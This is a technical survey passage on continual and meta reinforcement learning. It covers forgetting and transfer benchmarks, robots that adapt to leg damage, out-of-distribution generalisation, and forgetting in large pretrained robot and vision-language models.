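| PackNet | 0.703 | 0.000 | −0.111 | −0.194 |
| Progressive network | 0.760 | 0.000 | −0.063 | −0.111 |
| CompoNet | 0.803 | 0.000 | −0.007 | −0.089 |
| FAME | 0.860 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.022 |

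CompoNet's score of −0.007 is zero within the margin of error. While learning each task, the arm failed as often with CompoNet as with a fresh network, so the stored policies saved no training. With PackNet it failed 11 per cent more often than with a fresh network, and with plain fine-tuning 29 per cent more often. The three methods that never forget did better on the first sequence than on the other two. CompoNet scored about −0.13 on each of those two, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it learns without interference.

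Adding the forgetting to the final success rate gives the average success right after training on each task, which is 0.89 for the reset network. Ten fresh networks, one stored for each task, would therefore have scored 0.89, more than PackNet, the progressive network or CompoNet. Like those three methods, this one needs to know which task is running. Over all three sequences, the stored networks would have scored 0.80, against 0.62 for the progressive network, 0.61 for CompoNet and 0.49 for PackNet.

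The results depend on the training set-up as well as the method. On the ten tasks of Continual World, Sun and colleagues measured a forward transfer of −0.086 for PackNet and −0.123 for fine-tuning, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues had found clearly positive values. In the 2026 study, fresh networks reached a success rate of only 0.39 on these tasks, and the team could run PackNet on them only three times.

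Fine-tuning transfers a lot when the tasks are more alike. Sun and colleagues also trained PPO agents on ten variants of the video game Space Invaders and seven of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Forward transfer on Space Invaders and Freeway, respectively, was 0.65 and 0.53 for fine-tuning, 0.06 and 0.21 for the progressive network, and 0.17 and 0.18 for PackNet. The old weights therefore contained much useful knowledge, but the methods that protected them made little use of it.

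FAME, Sun and colleagues' own method, is designed to reuse old knowledge only where it helps. One network learns the current task, and another collects skills from all the tasks so far. When a new task begins, FAME briefly tests the previous task's network, the collecting network and a random one, then continues training from whichever performs best. After the task, the collecting network learns to imitate the new policy and also trains on stored examples from the old ones. Neither network grows, but the method requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins.

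FAME had the highest final success rate on all three sequences, but its forward transfer on them was about zero. One possible reason is that the test measures how well a network performs before training, which is a poor predictor of how fast it will learn. On a sequence that repeated the same simplified Atari games, FAME picked the collecting network for 95 per cent of the familiar games, and forward transfer was higher, at 0.16.

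### Two reasons why a trained network learns badly

Forgetting appears when an agent returns to an old task. Negative forward transfer scores come from new tasks and have two explanations.

Negative transfer occurs when what an agent learned on one task makes a particular other task harder, so it depends on the pair of tasks. Loss of plasticity is a general decline in a network's ability to learn any new task. An agent can suffer from either without forgetting what it has learned.

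A network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning, when its units get stuck at zero. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 5 and its input x always lies between −1 and 1. The result is never higher than −3, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the unit dead. Reinforcement learning seems especially prone to this because the value estimates that the network trains towards keep shifting, even within one task.

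In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) argue that loss of plasticity is not the whole explanation. They trained an arm for three million steps on each of three Meta-World tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall, and closing a window. Fresh networks learned the pushing and window tasks easily. After the sweeping task, both SAC and PPO failed completely at pushing, even though their weights were free to change. Both then did much better at closing the window.

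Two of four common indicators of lost plasticity suggested damage to the network (many inactive units and less varied internal features), but the other two did not. Four remedies, each aimed at one of these indicators, did not restore pushing performance to the level of a fresh network.

Ahn and colleagues argue that a network that had lost its general ability to learn would have failed at the window task too. This argument is not conclusive, because closing a window may be easy enough for a damaged network. Their larger experiment is more convincing. They ran 780 trials with pairs of tasks and found that the outcome depended on the first task, the second task, and the algorithm. With SAC, pushing tasks did little harm to later tasks but were hard to learn after others. Learning suffered whether sweeping tasks came first or second, and plate-sliding tasks were nearly unaffected. The harm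 was generally greater with PPO than with SAC.

Frozen knowledge can also hinder learning. In another test, Ahn and colleagues reset the learning network before the pushing task but fed it features from a second network that stored the earlier skills. The agent still struggled, though it learned the task without this connection. The connection works much like the side connections in a progressive network, which may explain why progressive networks gain so little from their old columns.

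### Reset and Distill

Resetting a network restores its ability to learn. Within a single task this costs little, because the agent can quickly retrain on its replay buffer, but in a sequence of tasks a reset erases every old skill. Reset and Distill (R&D) avoids this by using separate networks for learning and remembering:

1. An online network learns the new task from random weights.
2. The trained policy generates a set of a million steps.
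3. An offline network learns to copy the policy's action probabilities on these steps. This is called distillation.
4. The program stores 10,000 of these examples, so that the offline network can rehearse them during later tasks.
5. The program resets the online network.

The offline network minimises its KL divergence from the new and old policies:

KL(π_new ‖ π_offline) + Σ KL(π_offline ‖ π_old)

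averaged over the steps from the new task and over the stored examples from the old ones. Nothing flows back from the offline network to the online one, so old skills cannot disturb new learning.

Ahn and colleagues tested R&D on sequences of eight Meta-World tasks, with ten runs per sequence. They designed the "hard" sequence so that six of its tasks each followed a task that made it harder to learn. They measured transfer as the success rate at the end of training on a task minus the success rate of a network trained on that task from scratch, so the measure does not capture learning speed. The figures are from the 2024 version of the paper.

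| Method, hard sequence | Transfer, SAC | Transfer, PPO | Forgetting, SAC | Forgetting, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −0.500 | −0.624 | 0.504 | 0.331 |
| EWC | −0.457 | −0.676 | 0.512 | 0.281 |
| ClonEx (cloning only for PPO) | −0.513 | −0.608 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| R&D | −0.041 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

ClonEx, which transferred well in Continual World, again forgot almost nothing here, but its success rate on new tasks was about 50 percentage points below that of a fresh network. Its strong result on the earlier benchmark therefore depended on tasks that rarely interfere with each other. On an "easy" sequence without harmful pairs, ClonEx with SAC scored −0.057 and R&D −0.002, and their average success was similar. PPO seems to forget less than SAC under fine-tuning, but it also learned fewer tasks and so had less to forget.

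With R&D, an agent learns each task about as well as a fresh network does. By design it cannot do better, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not produce positive transfer. If the trained policy has to run in the environment for a million steps before each distillation, R&D also needs a third more experience than a fresh network. Reusing SAC's replay buffer would avoid the extra steps, but the offline policy then performed worse. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later version of the work presented at ICLR, adds results for Atari games.

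### Does a modular model reuse its parts?

Every new Meta-World task contains something unfamiliar, so slow learning does not prove that an agent fails to reuse its knowledge. Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, therefore designed six short sequences whose final task combines the earlier ones. In one, the arm learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. They measured forward transfer only on the final task, as the gain in learning speed over a fresh model.

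All the agents used world models. Between tasks, Zhou and colleagues kept the part of the model that predicts the environment and reset the parts for reward, value and policy, so any benefit from old knowledge had to come from the world model.

The first experiments combined ordinary world models with existing methods for reducing forgetting. Replaying 5 per cent of the old steps gave the highest forward transfer and about half as much forgetting as fine-tuning. Replay had failed badly in Continual World, but there the critic also had to train on the old tasks. EWC learned the final task more slowly than a fresh model. PackNet forgot almost nothing and transferred reasonably well, but it ran short of trainable weights because it froze a quarter of the free ones after each task. By the fourth task, only 42 per cent of the network could still change.

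The modular model, PWM, predicts the environment with several small networks, called experts. Zhou and colleagues added three experts for each task and froze the old ones. A router learned how much weight to give each expert, old or new, on the current task. They compared PWM with TD-MPC2, the model it extends, which has a single prediction network. Both used the same frozen, pretrained image encoder. The scores are averages over the six sequences, out of 100.

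| Model | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 with fine-tuning | 34.97 | 38.11 |
| PWM | 3.85 | 36.18 |

PWM nearly eliminated forgetting, but it learned the final task no faster than the ordinary model, even though it reused its old experts. With the new experts switched off for the final task, performance stayed close to normal in a sequence of moving objects between coloured bins, and remained substantial in a reaching sequence and the drawer sequence. With only the new experts, the model did poorly. Giving all experts equal weight also worked much worse than using the learned weights, so the router had learned something useful about which experts to combine.

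In three sequences, the router's weights matched how the tasks were related. For the third bin task, for example, it raised the weight of experts from a related earlier task to 1.2 times its previous value and cut that of experts from an unrelated one to 0.57 times. The other three sequences, including the drawer sequence, showed no such pattern. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the router uses one fixed mixture of experts for the whole task. To put a cube in a drawer, the arm needs the drawer experts first and the cube experts afterwards, but the router cannot switch between them.

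PWM's advantage over TD-MPC2 also depended on its encoder, which was pretrained on expert demonstrations of all the tasks, including later ones. When both models learned their own encoders, PWM performed no better than TD-MPC2. Its experts were frozen while the encoder kept changing, so they received inputs different from those they had trained on.

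## A legged robot that loses a leg

The robot arms in the previous experiments trained for a million steps on each new task. A robot that loses a leg while walking has a few seconds at most before it falls or drifts off course. Most of what it has learned is still valid, because gravity, the ground and the remaining legs have not changed, but a gait that relied on every leg no longer works. Meta-learning prepares for this by training an agent on many variants of a task, until it can adapt to a new one from a few observations.

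*Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration on a real robot, a small one with six legs. The experiments also used several simulated robots.

### Training a model that is easy to correct

The method uses a dynamics model, which is a neural world model that predicts only the next state. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the smallest average error over all the recorded data. Nagabandi and colleagues instead looked for weights that predict well after a small correction. Each round of training has four steps:

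1. Pick a random moment t in the recorded movement.
2. Correct a copy of the weights, using only the M steps before t.
3. Measure how well the corrected copy predicts the K steps after t.
4. Change the original weights so that this error becomes smaller.

The objective is to choose θ and ψ to minimise the average of

L(the next K steps, θ′), where θ′ = u(the last M steps, θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the corrected ones and L for the prediction error. The update rule u has its own parameters, ψ. In the simulations, M and K were between 10 and 32 steps. The method treats every moment as a possible new task, so the robot needs no signal that conditions have changed. The method assumes only that conditions stay the same within each short segment.

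The two versions of the method differ in the update rule. The gradient-based version, GrBAL, takes one step of gradient descent:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(the last M steps, θ)

The step size α can be fixed or learned along with the weights. The recurrent version, ReBAL, uses a network with an internal memory, and meta-training determines how the network updates that memory as it reads the last M steps.

### An example with one weight

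Suppose the model has a single weight θ, the distance in centimetres that a full-speed command moves the robot in one step. In half of the training data the robot is intact and moves 1.0 cm on average. In the other half a leg is damaged and it moves 0.4 cm. Single steps scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm, so an average over 16 steps is typically off by 0.1 cm. If L is half the mean squared error, the correction is

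θ′ = θ − α (θ − average of the last 16 steps)

The error after the correction is smallest when θ = 0.7 and α = 0.9. If the last 16 steps averaged 0.45 cm, the corrected weight is 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. If they averaged 0.95 cm, it is 0.925. The starting value of 0.7 is off by 0.3 cm for both robots, but after one correction the typical error is about 0.09 cm.

The best step size α is large enough to move the weight far enough from its starting value, but small enough that the weight doesn't follow the noise in the last 16 steps too closely.

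With a full network, the correction also has to carry over to situations that are missing from the recent data. The last 16 steps may contain only straight walking, but the robot also needs to predict what will happen if it turns. In the commuter example, correcting the estimate for the bridge spoiled the estimate for the ring road because the two roads shared a weight. Meta-training makes this sharing useful by favouring weights for which a correction on one movement also improves the predictions for others.

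### From predictions to a gait

The robot has no stored policy. At each step, a planner generates many possible action sequences (1,000 or 2,500 sequences of 15 actions in the simulated tests), and the corrected model predicts where each would lead. The planner chooses an action based on the predicted rewards, the robot carries it out, and the process repeats with a new correction. Because the plans are short, errors in the model have little time to add up.

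Planning needs no policy retraining, which was the slow part of adaptation in the grid worlds. The agent there quickly corrected its rule about the lock but took far longer to retrain its policy. However, the walking robots were rewarded at every step for moving forward, so looking 15 steps ahead was enough. A planner with that limit would not find a key that leads to a reward only much later.

### Disabled joints and a missing leg

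In the simulations, Nagabandi and colleagues varied the conditions during training and then tested the robots on changes that went further.

| Simulated robot | Variants in training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | A randomly chosen joint is disabled | A joint that had always worked in training fails, or the disabled joint changes during the run |
| Two-legged runner | Gentle slopes | A steep hill |
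| Two-legged runner | Floating blocks with varied friction and damping | One particular set of blocks |
| Four-legged "ant" | A randomly chosen leg is crippled | A leg that had always worked in training fails, or a leg fails during the run |

The experiments compared GrBAL and ReBAL with an ordinary dynamics model trained on the same amount of data, with and without a gradient step at test time, and with two model-free methods, one of them a meta-learner. With equal data, GrBAL and ReBAL did better than the others in every test, and GrBAL was usually the better of the two.

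Taking gradient steps helped the ordinary model, which had no meta-training, in unfamiliar conditions. But when conditions changed quickly, the model did worse with these steps than without them. Gradient steps alone were therefore not enough, and the model also needed starting weights that suited them, which meta-training provided.

Another baseline was a model trained with unlimited data from the test condition alone, which is a generous version of learning from scratch. GrBAL beat it on the floating blocks and when the ant's leg failed during the run.

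All the model-based methods trained on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of real experience, while the model-free methods needed about two days' worth to converge. The paper reports a 1,000-fold saving in data, but these times imply a 16- to 32-fold saving. With its two days of data, the model-free meta-learner performed about as well as GrBAL on the runner and better on the ant.

The real robot had two motors, each driving the three legs on one side. Nagabandi and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. On these surfaces, adaptation made little difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, GrBAL followed the path more closely in five and the ordinary model in six, with one tie.

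They then removed a leg, put the robot on a slope, gave it a load to pull, or introduced an error into its measured position. None of these conditions had occurred in training. GrBAL kept the robot close to its path and clearly outperformed the ordinary model, whether or not the ordinary model took gradient steps. It adapted to the missing leg using only the robot's most recent steps. The robot's simple controls may have helped. The controller sets only two motor speeds, so a missing leg may mostly change how far each side pushes the robot, which can also vary between surfaces.

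### Why nothing is overwritten

After every step, GrBAL discards the corrected weights and returns to the meta-trained ones. The robot therefore keeps what it learned before the damage, however long it walks on five legs. If someone replaces the leg, the model fits the intact robot again as soon as the last M steps were all taken with six legs. The parking agents lost their skill at perpendicular parking because each of their updates started from the result of the previous one.

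However, the robot does not accumulate experience. After an hour without the leg, its model is no better than it was after the first few seconds, because each correction uses only the last M steps. If one correction cannot make the model accurate enough, more walking will not help.

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) addresses this with several sets of weights, one for each condition the agent seems to have met. The agent estimates which condition it is in and keeps training the matching set. If the data fit none of them, it adds a new one. It can therefore specialise a model to a lasting change without damaging the others. This is similar to the pole-balancing agent's physics-indexed archive, but it stores dynamics models instead of policies.

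### Legs that weaken over several episodes

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) applies meta-learning directly to a policy. In its walking experiment, a simulated six-legged robot gradually loses the use of two legs as their force falls evenly from full strength to zero over a series of episodes. The robot has to change its gait from one episode to the next.

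Their training objective fits this kind of change. It takes pairs of consecutive tasks, updates the policy with experience from the first, and scores it on the second. The policy can therefore learn to anticipate. If a leg's strength has fallen to two-thirds, the update can already prepare for a strength of one-half. In formula, with T₁ and T₂ as the two tasks,

φ = θ − α ∇L(experience from T₁), with θ and α chosen to minimise the loss of φ on T₂

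The method takes up to five such steps, each with its own learned step size. Like GrBAL, it always starts from the same θ. Al-Shedivat and colleagues tried continuing from the previous policy instead, but training was unstable and often diverged. On the real sequence, the robot cannot replay each task with the original policy, so the method reuses experience collected with the current policy and reweights it to correct for the difference between the two policies.

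In their experiments, the meta-learned updates clearly beat other ways of adapting from a few episodes, including in a simulated wrestling game where the opponents improved between rounds. But the method assumes that each task contains some information about the next one, which isn't true when a leg breaks without warning. The last episode before the break would prepare the policy for an intact robot, and the policy could adapt only after an episode of walking badly. GrBAL makes a similar assumption over a much shorter time, so it loses a fraction of a second instead of an episode.

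### Inferring the damage

A robot can adapt by taking gradient steps, or it can keep all its weights fixed and estimate what has changed. In the second approach, the policy receives the current state and a context, a short list of numbers that describes the robot's condition. During training, the policy learns what to do for each context. After a change, a second network estimates the context from recent time steps.

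Qi, Li and Huang (2025), in *TIMRL*, distinguish gradient-based, recurrent and context-based meta-learning. They point out that common context-based methods represent the context with a single bell curve, which suits conditions that differ by degree, such as running speed, but not conditions of different kinds. If a locked joint corresponds to a context of −1 and a heavy load to +1, an estimate halfway between them would describe a robot with neither problem. *TIMRL* instead uses several bell curves and trains a separate network to choose among them.

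Some methods combine the two kinds of adaptation. Anne, Wilkinson and Li (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments*, trained a dynamics model for a simulated four-legged robot, with a separate context for each training condition. At every step, their method selects the context that best explains the recent data, then updates both the context and the model's weights with gradient steps, starting from the meta-trained values. In a test that included normal walking, a blocked hip motor, slippery ground and outside pushes, the robot covered 5.1 metres on average, against 2.6 metres with a model trained only on normal walking. The robot had met all four conditions in training. Learning each condition, including walking with a missing leg, took 300 episodes of ten seconds, or 50 minutes of simulated time.

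*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) also uses gradient steps, but only to update the estimate of the dynamics. Meta-training sets the shared weights and an initial estimate. The robot then corrects the estimate by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of its actions.

Inferring a context is faster than taking a gradient step because it needs only one pass through a network. But the policy is then limited to behaviour it learned for some context in training. A gradient step can in principle produce behaviour that no training condition required, if the recent data give a useful gradient.

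### A real robot with a stiff leg

In most recent work with real robots, the controller infers the change. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a 15.7 kg four-legged robot. They varied the joint limits, body weight, motor strength and ground friction during training, and gave the policy the true joint limits and body weight as input. They then froze the policy and trained a second network to estimate these two inputs from the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds. The second network's training data covered 36 versions of the body and 147 million time steps, equivalent to 34 days of walking.

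On the real robot, they either restricted the three joints of the front right leg to a fraction of their normal range or put battery packs on the robot's back. They ran ten trials per condition, with the change present from the start. The table gives success rates and seconds, converted back from the paper's normalised scores.

| Condition | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation | Time to failure without | Time to failure with |
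|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% | 5 s | 13 s |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% | 2 s | 4 s |
| Extra 2.5 kg | 30% | 70% | 6 s | 12 s |
| Extra 5 kg | 0% | 50% | 4 s | 10 s |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed in seven of ten trials with a nearly rigid leg. Li and colleagues also made changes while the robot was walking. The estimates settled within about 0.4 seconds, and the robot began to use its stiff leg as a crutch. For these sudden changes, the paper shows individual trials instead of success rates.

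This adaptation can't cause forgetting because all weights stay frozen. If someone takes the batteries off, the second network's estimate can return to normal as quickly as it changed. The damage was mild compared with losing a leg, since the control software imposed the joint limits and the leg stayed attached. The second network estimates joint properties and body weight, but has no output to indicate a missing limb.

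*LocoFormer* (2025) uses a policy that learns which features of the body matter from a long record of recent movement, without a fixed list of properties. This allows one policy to control many kinds of robots, but training it takes far more computation than training one for a single robot, and a designer still has to write the program that generates the training bodies. Li and colleagues tested a similar policy in simulation, and it generally did worse than their method, which uses explicit estimates, when the body differed from normal. They also note that such policies need several seconds of history, which is a long time for a robot that is about to fall.

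### Changes outside the training range

All these methods need to train on suitable variants before the change happens. In the one-weight example, suppose the training data had contained only an intact robot that moves 1.0 cm per step and a slightly worn one that moves 0.9 cm. The best starting value would be 0.95 and the best step size only 0.2, because most of the difference between two short samples would be noise. If a leg then broke and the robot moved 0.4 cm per step, the correction would lower the estimate only to 0.84. With no variation in training, the best step size would be zero, and the model would not adapt.

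Nagabandi and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated arm that had to cope with outside forces. They trained five models on the same amount of data but varied the range of forces. The model trained on the widest range did best, and the one trained without any forces did worst. The three in between performed about equally well under a force that none of them had been trained on. The training range therefore matters, but a model can still cope with a force somewhat outside it.

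A theoretical result describes the same limit. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves an upper bound on how much lower the average return can be in the test environments than in training. One term of the bound is

√(2D) / (1 − γ)

where D measures the mismatch between the two sets of environments and γ is the discount factor. Adding more training variants of the same kind doesn't reduce this term. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound stops being informative once D reaches 0.5. It then no longer rules out complete failure, though it doesn't predict failure either.

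The drop can be large in experiments. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to reach a point or push an object to one. In the harder test, the goals lay outside the area containing the training goals. The table shows success rates for a gradient-based method (MAML), a recurrent one (RL²), one that infers a context (VariBAD) and their own method, TAVT.

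| Method | Reaching, familiar area | Reaching, outside it | Pushing, familiar area | Pushing, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The gradient-based method lost about half of its success on reaching and two-fifths on pushing, so the flexibility of gradient steps gave it no advantage in these tests. The "familiar" figures come from agents trained on the whole area, so the narrower training may explain part of the drop.

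TAVT creates virtual tasks by mixing the contexts of real ones. The mixing weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For example, mixing contexts of 1 and 2 with weights of −0.5 and 1.5 gives a context of 2.5, which is larger than both. A decoder network predicts what would happen in the virtual task, and the policy trains on these predictions.

Predicting different physics this way is harder than predicting different goals. On simulated walkers of varying weight, errors in the predicted next states led to overestimated values. The best setting mixed 10 per cent of the predicted next state with 90 per cent of a real one. With that mix, TAVT performed nearly as well as an agent trained on all the weights. But these tests used only weights between the two training ranges, which were up to 0.5 times and 3 to 3.5 times the normal weight.

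### Preparing for contexts that have not occurred

In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recordings of many variants, then tested them on changes in weight and friction beyond the training range. They argue that earlier work focused on improving context estimates and overlooked the policy. Even when the estimate of an unfamiliar condition is good, the policy has never received that input, so its response is unpredictable.

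Their method, PLATO, therefore trains the policy on invented contexts. It pushes each context away from the centre of the training contexts, and those already far out move most. One at twice the average distance from the centre moves four times as far as one at the average distance. Several dynamics models then predict a short sequence for the invented context. The more the models disagree about a step, the less that step counts in training:

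weight = 1 / (1 + λ × disagreement)

where λ sets how cautious the method is. The value estimates train only on real data, so errors in the invented sequences don't enter them directly.

The table compares average returns over five runs for PLATO and CSRO, the earlier method whose context network PLATO uses. In the first four rows, a robot's physics change, and in the last, the direction the ant has to run changes.

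| Change | CSRO, inside range | CSRO, outside range | PLATO, inside range | PLATO, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, weight | 556 | 494 | 584 | 508 |
| Hopper, friction | 584 | 358 | 526 | 369 |
| Walker, weight | 311 | 315 | 507 | 401 |
| Walker, friction | 386 | 361 | 682 | 649 |
| Ant, direction | 547 | −17 | 617 | 139 |

CSRO's loss ranged from nothing to 39 per cent when the physics changed, but it lost everything when the direction changed. This may be because a gait for a slightly heavier body is still roughly right, whereas running in the wrong direction gets no reward.

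PLATO had the highest average return outside the range on all eight test problems, but on the two hopper problems its lead over the best earlier method was smaller than the variation between runs. It also didn't consistently reduce the relative drop in return. On the walker with changed weight, PLATO lost 21 per cent while CSRO lost nothing, though PLATO started from a much higher return. Some of PLATO's benefit therefore comes from better performance in general. Part of the drop may also occur because conditions outside the range are harder.

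A better world model didn't remove the problem either. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best method on the ant task scored 269 for familiar directions and 59 for unfamiliar ones. Like Kim and colleagues' arm tasks, the ant task changes the goal but not the physics, so these scores don't measure how well a robot would cope with a missing leg.

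### Searching for a gait after the damage

If designers cannot foresee the damage, the robot can look for a new gait afterwards. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) uses a fast mathematical model of the robot's body in an evolutionary search for a gait that works without the missing legs. The method restored walking in simulations with one or two legs missing and worked on a real six-legged robot. It needs no training on damaged bodies, but it needs a correct model of the damaged body and doesn't yet cover partly broken legs.

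Another approach is to prepare a few gaits and choose between them. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a detector that uses a four-legged robot's own sensors to identify which leg has failed, so that the controller can switch to a suitable three-legged gait. Like switching to a stored policy, this doesn't overwrite anything, but it helps only with faults the designers have prepared for.

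Tests of recovery are also becoming more realistic. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) damages a simulated six-legged robot while it walks, by detaching a leg, breaking off its lower part or locking its joints. The simulation does not put the robot back on its feet, and the broken parts stay on the ground as obstacles. The paper scores each stretch of walking by the geometric mean of its scores for speed, drift, energy use and stability. A robot that walks fast but keeps losing its balance gets zero for stability and so zero overall, which an ordinary average would not guarantee.

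## Do large pretrained models forget less?

Most networks in the earlier experiments were small and had trained on little besides the experiment's tasks. A large pretrained model has billions of weights and has already learned from a broad collection of images, text or robot recordings. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether such models still forget. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models controlling a robot arm kept nearly all their old skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answering questions about images lost much of what they had learned through reinforcement learning.

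### Robot models that imitate demonstrations

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings of robots. Liu, Kim and colleagues compared two such models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, which have about three billion weights each, with three small policies of 15 to 26 million weights. The small policies started from random weights, apart from a frozen text encoder.

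The tests came from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks grouped into suites of ten. In one suite the arm picks up a bowl from ten different places, and in another it puts ten different groceries into a basket. A third keeps the same scene but changes the goal, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, changes the scene, the objects and the goal. Earlier skills remain correct as new tasks are learned, so any drop in performance on earlier tasks is forgetting.

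The models learned each task in turn by imitating the actions in recorded demonstrations, without the rewards or trial and error of reinforcement learning. A replay buffer kept 10, 100 or 1,000 steps from each earlier task, about 0.2, 2 or 20 per cent of that task's data, and supplied half of the training examples.

The table gives averages over the first three suites. Forgetting is the success rate right after training on a task minus the rate at later checkpoints.

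| Model | Success right after training, 1,000 steps kept | Forgetting, 1,000 steps | Forgetting, 100 steps | Forgetting, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Small diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With 100 steps per task, the large models forgot far less than the small ones. With 10 steps the gap seems to close, but a model that learns more also has more to forget. GR00T lost about four-fifths of its success, and the small transformer lost nearly all of its own.

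Without replay, the large models also forgot severely. On the grocery suite, Pi0 lost 0.70 of its success rate of 0.91, and EWC reduced the loss only to 0.61. The large pretrained models therefore still needed replay to keep their skills, but only a little.

Pretraining mainly helped Pi0 learn new tasks and made small buffers more effective. A copy of Pi0 with random starting weights also forgot nothing with 1,000 steps per task, but it reached a success rate of only 0.66, against 0.86 for the pretrained version. Much smaller copies forgot more.

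Liu, Kim and colleagues also measured how quickly a forgotten task could be relearned. They trained Pi0 with the smallest buffer, so that it forgot. They then took the part of the network that processes images and language, as it stood after the next task, and retrained on the earlier task with all its demonstrations. Pi0 regained its best success rate in 6 to 11 per cent of the steps it had first needed. The small transformer needed 33 per cent in one suite and 136 to 187 per cent in the others. Much of Pi0's old skill had therefore survived in the weights even though the robot could no longer perform the task. However, Pi0 had learned only one other task in between, and the baseline was its own first attempt, which already benefited from pretraining.

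### Real robots and altered scenes

LIBERO may understate forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that its tasks are similar, that pretraining data may include them, and that earlier studies scaled the robot's actions using statistics from tasks the model had not yet trained on. They trained π0.5, a successor to Pi0, on ten real robot-arm tasks, such as hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt, and gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100.

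When trained on five one-armed tasks in turn, the model without replay lost an average of 81 points on the earlier tasks. Replay eliminated the loss and gave a final average of 97, compared with 83 for a model trained on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps. Even the smallest buffer, which held one demonstration of each earlier task by the paper's formula, limited the loss to about 9 points.

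Alternating one-armed and two-armed tasks was harder. Training on a one-armed task suppressed the idle arm's movements and damaged the two-armed skills. Replaying more often, with two-armed examples twice as frequent, reduced the average loss to 2.7 points.

Replay protects a skill most reliably in the conditions the stored examples show. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment, then tested the old tasks in scenes with altered lighting, camera angles, object positions or wording. In the original scenes, Pi0 again forgot almost nothing. In the altered scenes, its success was lower from the start and fell by a further 0.16 to 0.48 on average as training continued, often reaching almost zero after one or two more tasks.

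Some of the necessary information was still in the network. A simple readout trained on the original scenes could not locate the objects in the altered scenes, but one trained on the altered scenes often could. This result comes from one model and one training run.

### Reinforcement learning on five tasks in turn

Luo and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL, an open family of models that read text and images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on five tasks in turn. The tasks were answering questions about medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, solving geometry problems, reassembling a cut-up picture and reading financial charts. Training took 300 steps on the first task and 600 on each later one, or 400 for the largest model. The researchers chose recent datasets on which the models did badly at first, to reduce the chance that pretraining had covered them.

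Luo and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the correct answers, with several reinforcement learning methods, which sample answers from the model and raise the probability of those with high rewards. Of the reinforcement learning methods, GSPO had the highest final accuracy for the 2- and 4-billion-weight models. None of the methods used replay. The table shows the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy in per cent, right after training on each task and after the last task. CPO is Luo and colleagues' own remedy for forgetting.

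| Task | Supervised | GSPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 74.2 → 52.1 | 69.3 → 58.4 | 69.3 → 68.9 |
| Shortest path | 72.8 → 5.7 | 85.9 → 43.2 | 83.6 → 73.7 |
| Geometry | 46.8 → 37.4 | 61.5 → 48.8 | 66.2 → 65.7 |
| Cut-up picture | 85.5 → 71.8 | 87.8 → 83.3 | 79.8 → 78.5 |
| Financial charts (last) | 34.6 | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| Average loss, first four tasks | 28 | 18 | 3 |

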